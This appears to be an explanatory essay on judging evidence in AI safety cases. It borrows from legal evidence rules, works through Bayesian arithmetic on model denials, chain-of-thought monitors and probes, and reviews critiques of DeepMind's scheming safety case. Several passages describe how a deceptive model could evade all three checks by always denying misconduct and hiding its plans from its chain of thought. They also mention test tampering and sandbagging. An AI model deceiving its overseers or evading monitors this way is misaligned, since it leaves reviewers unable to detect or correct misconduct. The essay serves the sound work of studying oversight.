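If the judge doesn't intervene, the juror examines only the easy evidence and gets the verdict wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, it becomes worth the juror's effort to examine the hard evidence, and the error rate falls to 10%. Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because in this model a judge may do best to exclude *more* evidence when the jury is more competent.

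A safety reviewer might find a fluent chain of thought easier to process than a set of validation results. Excluding the chain of thought helps only if validation results exist and she would otherwise neglect them. Lester and colleagues conclude that a judge's discretion is likely to work better than fixed rules of exclusion.

A threshold may also lead developers to produce better evidence. Mirjan Damaška, a comparative lawyer whose book Park (1998) reviews in *An Outsider's View of Common Law Evidence*, observes that the hearsay rule gives a party a reason to find the original speaker and call them as a witness. A judge without a jury can ask for better evidence directly, and so can a safety reviewer. But validation takes time, so it helps if the developer knows from the start that the reviewer will require it.

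Forensic science shows what happens when courts don't insist on evidence that a method is reliable. Koehler (2018) says in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* that scientific tests provide no reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that US courts have admitted. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) criticised several of these methods, then invited the Justice Department and others to submit any validation studies PCAST had overlooked. The department concluded that it had none to add. Rule 702 already required reliable methods, but many courts had treated reliability as a question of how much weight to give the evidence, rather than whether to admit it.

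These arguments support a threshold for reassuring evidence. A reviewer could consider all the evidence but give a denial, a clean chain of thought or a low probe score no weight in the developer's favour until the developer has measured how often that kind of evidence appears in runs where the model misbehaved. She could still act on a confession or an alarm immediately. No law or safety standard prescribes this rule.

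*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a different threshold, based on whether an evaluation kept enough records to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. If it did not, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", which does not imply wrongdoing. So far, Solozobov has demonstrated the method only on existing public traces and a synthetic example.

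### A worked example

Once evidence passes the threshold, the reviewer has to decide how much it should change her mind. The figures in this example are invented. Real miss rates vary widely between models, as we saw in the tests of self-reported conduct.

Suppose a coding model misbehaves in 2% of its runs, and an engineer asks it about every run afterwards. It denies misconduct in 98% of clean runs and 60% of bad ones, and confesses in the rest. Over 10,000 runs, the answers would be:

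| | Bad runs | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies misconduct | 120 | 9,604 | 9,724 |
| Model confesses | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,724 runs with a denial, 120 involve misconduct, so a denial lowers the chance of misconduct only from 2% to about 1.2%. Of the 276 runs with a confession, 80 involve misconduct, so a confession raises the chance to about 29%. Most confessions in this example are false, but a confession is still a much stronger reason to investigate a run than a denial is to stop investigating one.

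The likelihood ratio expresses this difference as a single number: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the model misbehaved, a confession has a ratio of 40/2, or 20, and a denial has a ratio of 60/98, or about 0.61. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless. To update the chance that the claim is true, the reviewer multiplies the odds by the ratio. After a confession, odds of 1 to 49 (a 2% chance) become 20 to 49 (29%).

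*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a claim can look well supported only because it was probable to begin with. The reviewer was already 98% confident that the run was clean before anybody asked the model, and the model's denial raises that only to 98.8%. A developer should therefore report both the final figure and how much each piece of evidence changed it.

Now add a monitor that reads the chain of thought, with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and a probe with rates of 30% and 5%. Suppose that the model denies misconduct and neither detector raises an alarm. If the three miss bad runs independently, the reviewer can multiply:

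- Bad runs that pass all three: 200 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 7.2
- Clean runs that pass all three: 9,800 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 8,668

The chance of misconduct in a run that passes is 7.2 out of about 8,675, or 0.08%. Three fairly poor sources of evidence seem to have reduced the risk by a factor of 24.

### When all three miss the same runs

That result assumes that the three checks miss bad runs independently, which can't be confirmed from their individual miss rates. The monitor misses 40 of the 200 bad runs. If the model also denies misconduct in all 40, and the probe misses all 40, then 40 bad runs pass instead of 7, and the chance of misconduct in a run that passes is about 0.46%. With the monitor alone, it would be 0.43%. The chance is slightly higher with all three checks because the denial and the probe remove some clean runs but no more bad ones.

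The truth will usually lie between these extremes, because some cases are harder than others for every detector. Suppose half of the bad runs are blatant and half are subtle:

| | Blatant runs | Subtle runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Monitor misses | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Probe misses | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| All three, if independent within each group | 0.2% | 14% | 7.1% |

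The averages are the same as before, but 7.1% of bad runs now pass all three instead of 3.6%. The chance of misconduct after three reassuring results is 0.16%, twice what simple multiplication gave.

Decades ago, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which twelve AI models wrote code for 224 problems. Code from different models also tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that layers of safety checks also miss the same cases more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

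The danger grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several protections all fail only once in ten billion times, if their failures are independent.

Overlap also complicates any threshold set for individual items. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes that courts admit evidence of a media file's authenticity only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 10. No court has adopted that figure. In the example, the ratios in favour of a clean run are 1.6 for the denial, 4.8 for the silent monitor and 3.2 for the silent probe, so none would qualify. Together they reach about 25 if the misses are independent, but only 4.4 if they overlap completely. The reviewer would therefore do better to set a threshold for the combined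 evidence.

A deceptive model could pass all the checks more often than those miss rates allow, even at the highest overlap, because it could make the miss rates wrong. Suppose it always denies misconduct, keeps its plans out of its chain of thought and avoids the activity that the probe detects. All 200 bad runs then pass with the same 8,668 clean ones, and the chance that a passing run involved misconduct is 2.3%. That is slightly higher than the 2% the reviewer started with, because the checks flag some clean runs and no bad ones.

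Even occasional evasion of this kind matters. If a tenth of the bad runs evade everything and the other nine-tenths behave as measured, about 26 bad runs pass, 20 of them evasions, and the chance of misconduct is 0.3%. Adding more detectors that the model can also evade could not bring that chance below about 0.2%.

A check that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation would help much more. Suppose the misconduct is test tampering, and a comparison of the test files misses 1% of it whether or not the model tries to hide it. If the comparison never flags a clean run, finding no tampering reduces the 2.3% to about 0.02%, even though the model has completely defeated the other three methods.

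### How many planted cases are enough?

A developer can measure how much the three methods' misses overlap by running all three on the same planted bad runs and counting how many get past every one. Testing each method on a different set of runs would not measure this. With 300 planted runs and the miss rates above, about 11 would get past all three if the misses were independent, 21 with the mixture of blatant and subtle runs, and 60 with complete overlap. A result near 11 would be easy to distinguish from one near 60.

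Claims of very low miss rates need more cases. Suppose a detector misses nothing in 300 planted runs. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of catching each one, and the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The upper bound on the miss rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is therefore about 1%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

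| Planted cases, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3 billion | about one in a billion |

A single miss in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the true miss rate to about 1.6%. A monitor that misses 20 of 100 planted runs could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from 13% to 29%.

PCAST wanted forensic experts to report both the measured error rate and its upper bound. In a passage that the evidence scholar David Kaye quotes, it found that firearms analysis, which matches bullets to guns, did not yet meet its scientific standard. If courts allowed the evidence anyway, PCAST wanted them to hear the error rate from the one suitable study, which was 1 in 66 with a 95% confidence limit of 1 in 46. A safety-case reviewer could also ask for both a measured rate and a bound, and use the less favourable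 one.

The calculation treats the cases as independent draws from the kind of misconduct the safety case is about. Three hundred small variations on one tampering task could all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they might be equivalent to only a few independent cases.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran into many of these problems when they reviewed a real safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

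DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. DeepMind gave Gemini eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and the results indicated that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to an explanation of the main claim beforehand and comments on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias towards its own argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and stating its argument unusually clearly.

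The reviewers had trouble establishing what the safety case was meant to prove. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say whether that meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not specify whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

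The reviewers also disputed the first step of the safety case. It assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

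Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not stealth. The second is a weaker example because the loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Still, both suggest that a model with the right access might need to escape notice only once.

The evidence for the second step was weaker than you would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests, one on covering up traces and one on evading a classifier, gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. They considered two others weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without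 detection.

Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the results using confirmation theory, in which evidence supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Likelihood ratios are one way to quantify that comparison, but the reviewers decided not to publish any because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Another reason was that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

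They used verbal ratings instead, judging that the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that Gemini did poorly on tasks like these, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The two reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend trying it if there is time.

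The review also sets out three arguments against relying on the case:

- **The tests can't carry the conclusion.** DeepMind gave no proof that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose. Systems that could cause severe harm typically have to meet failure rates of around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no method that can establish such a rate by testing behaviour alone.
- **Human oversight may be weaker than assumed.** Models can work faster than people can review, and reviewers get tired or come to trust the system too much.
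- **Testing a product isn't enough.** A developer also needs controls on how it updates models, protection for its test software, and managers who can resist commercial pressure.

The reviewers judged the case by the standards of an industry such as aviation, and they acknowledge that its gaps are typical of AI safety cases. They worked mainly from published documents, so Google may have some of the missing material internally.

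DeepMind's reasons for withholding numbers apply to some parts of the worked example more than others. Subjectivity is less of a problem there, because a developer can plant tampering and count how often the model denies it. DeepMind could not measure how often models with top human-level stealth fail its tests, because nobody has a collection of models known to have that ability. The example's starting assumption that misconduct occurs in 2% of runs is harder to justify, though. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of misconduct after three independent reassuring results would be 0.45% instead of 0.08%.

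Overlap affects both cases. Suppose, for illustration, that each situational awareness test the model failed in DeepMind's case doubled the odds that it lacked situational awareness. Eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 2,048, but if the tests overlapped so much that they counted as only three, they would multiply the odds by 8.

The most serious doubt about the example is whether its results carry over to deployment, because a model may hide its own misconduct better than misconduct that engineers planted. Testing more planted cases would make the measured miss rates more precise but would not remove this doubt. With the same 2% starting figure, the chance of misconduct after three reassuring results ranged from 0.08% to 2.3%, depending on how often all three failed together.

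A developer that reports only the lowest figure has assumed away the largest uncertainty. Showing the reviewer the whole range and the assumption behind each figure would be more useful, because she could then ask for evidence on the assumption that matters most. In this example, that assumption is about how well the three methods detect misconduct that a model is trying to hide.
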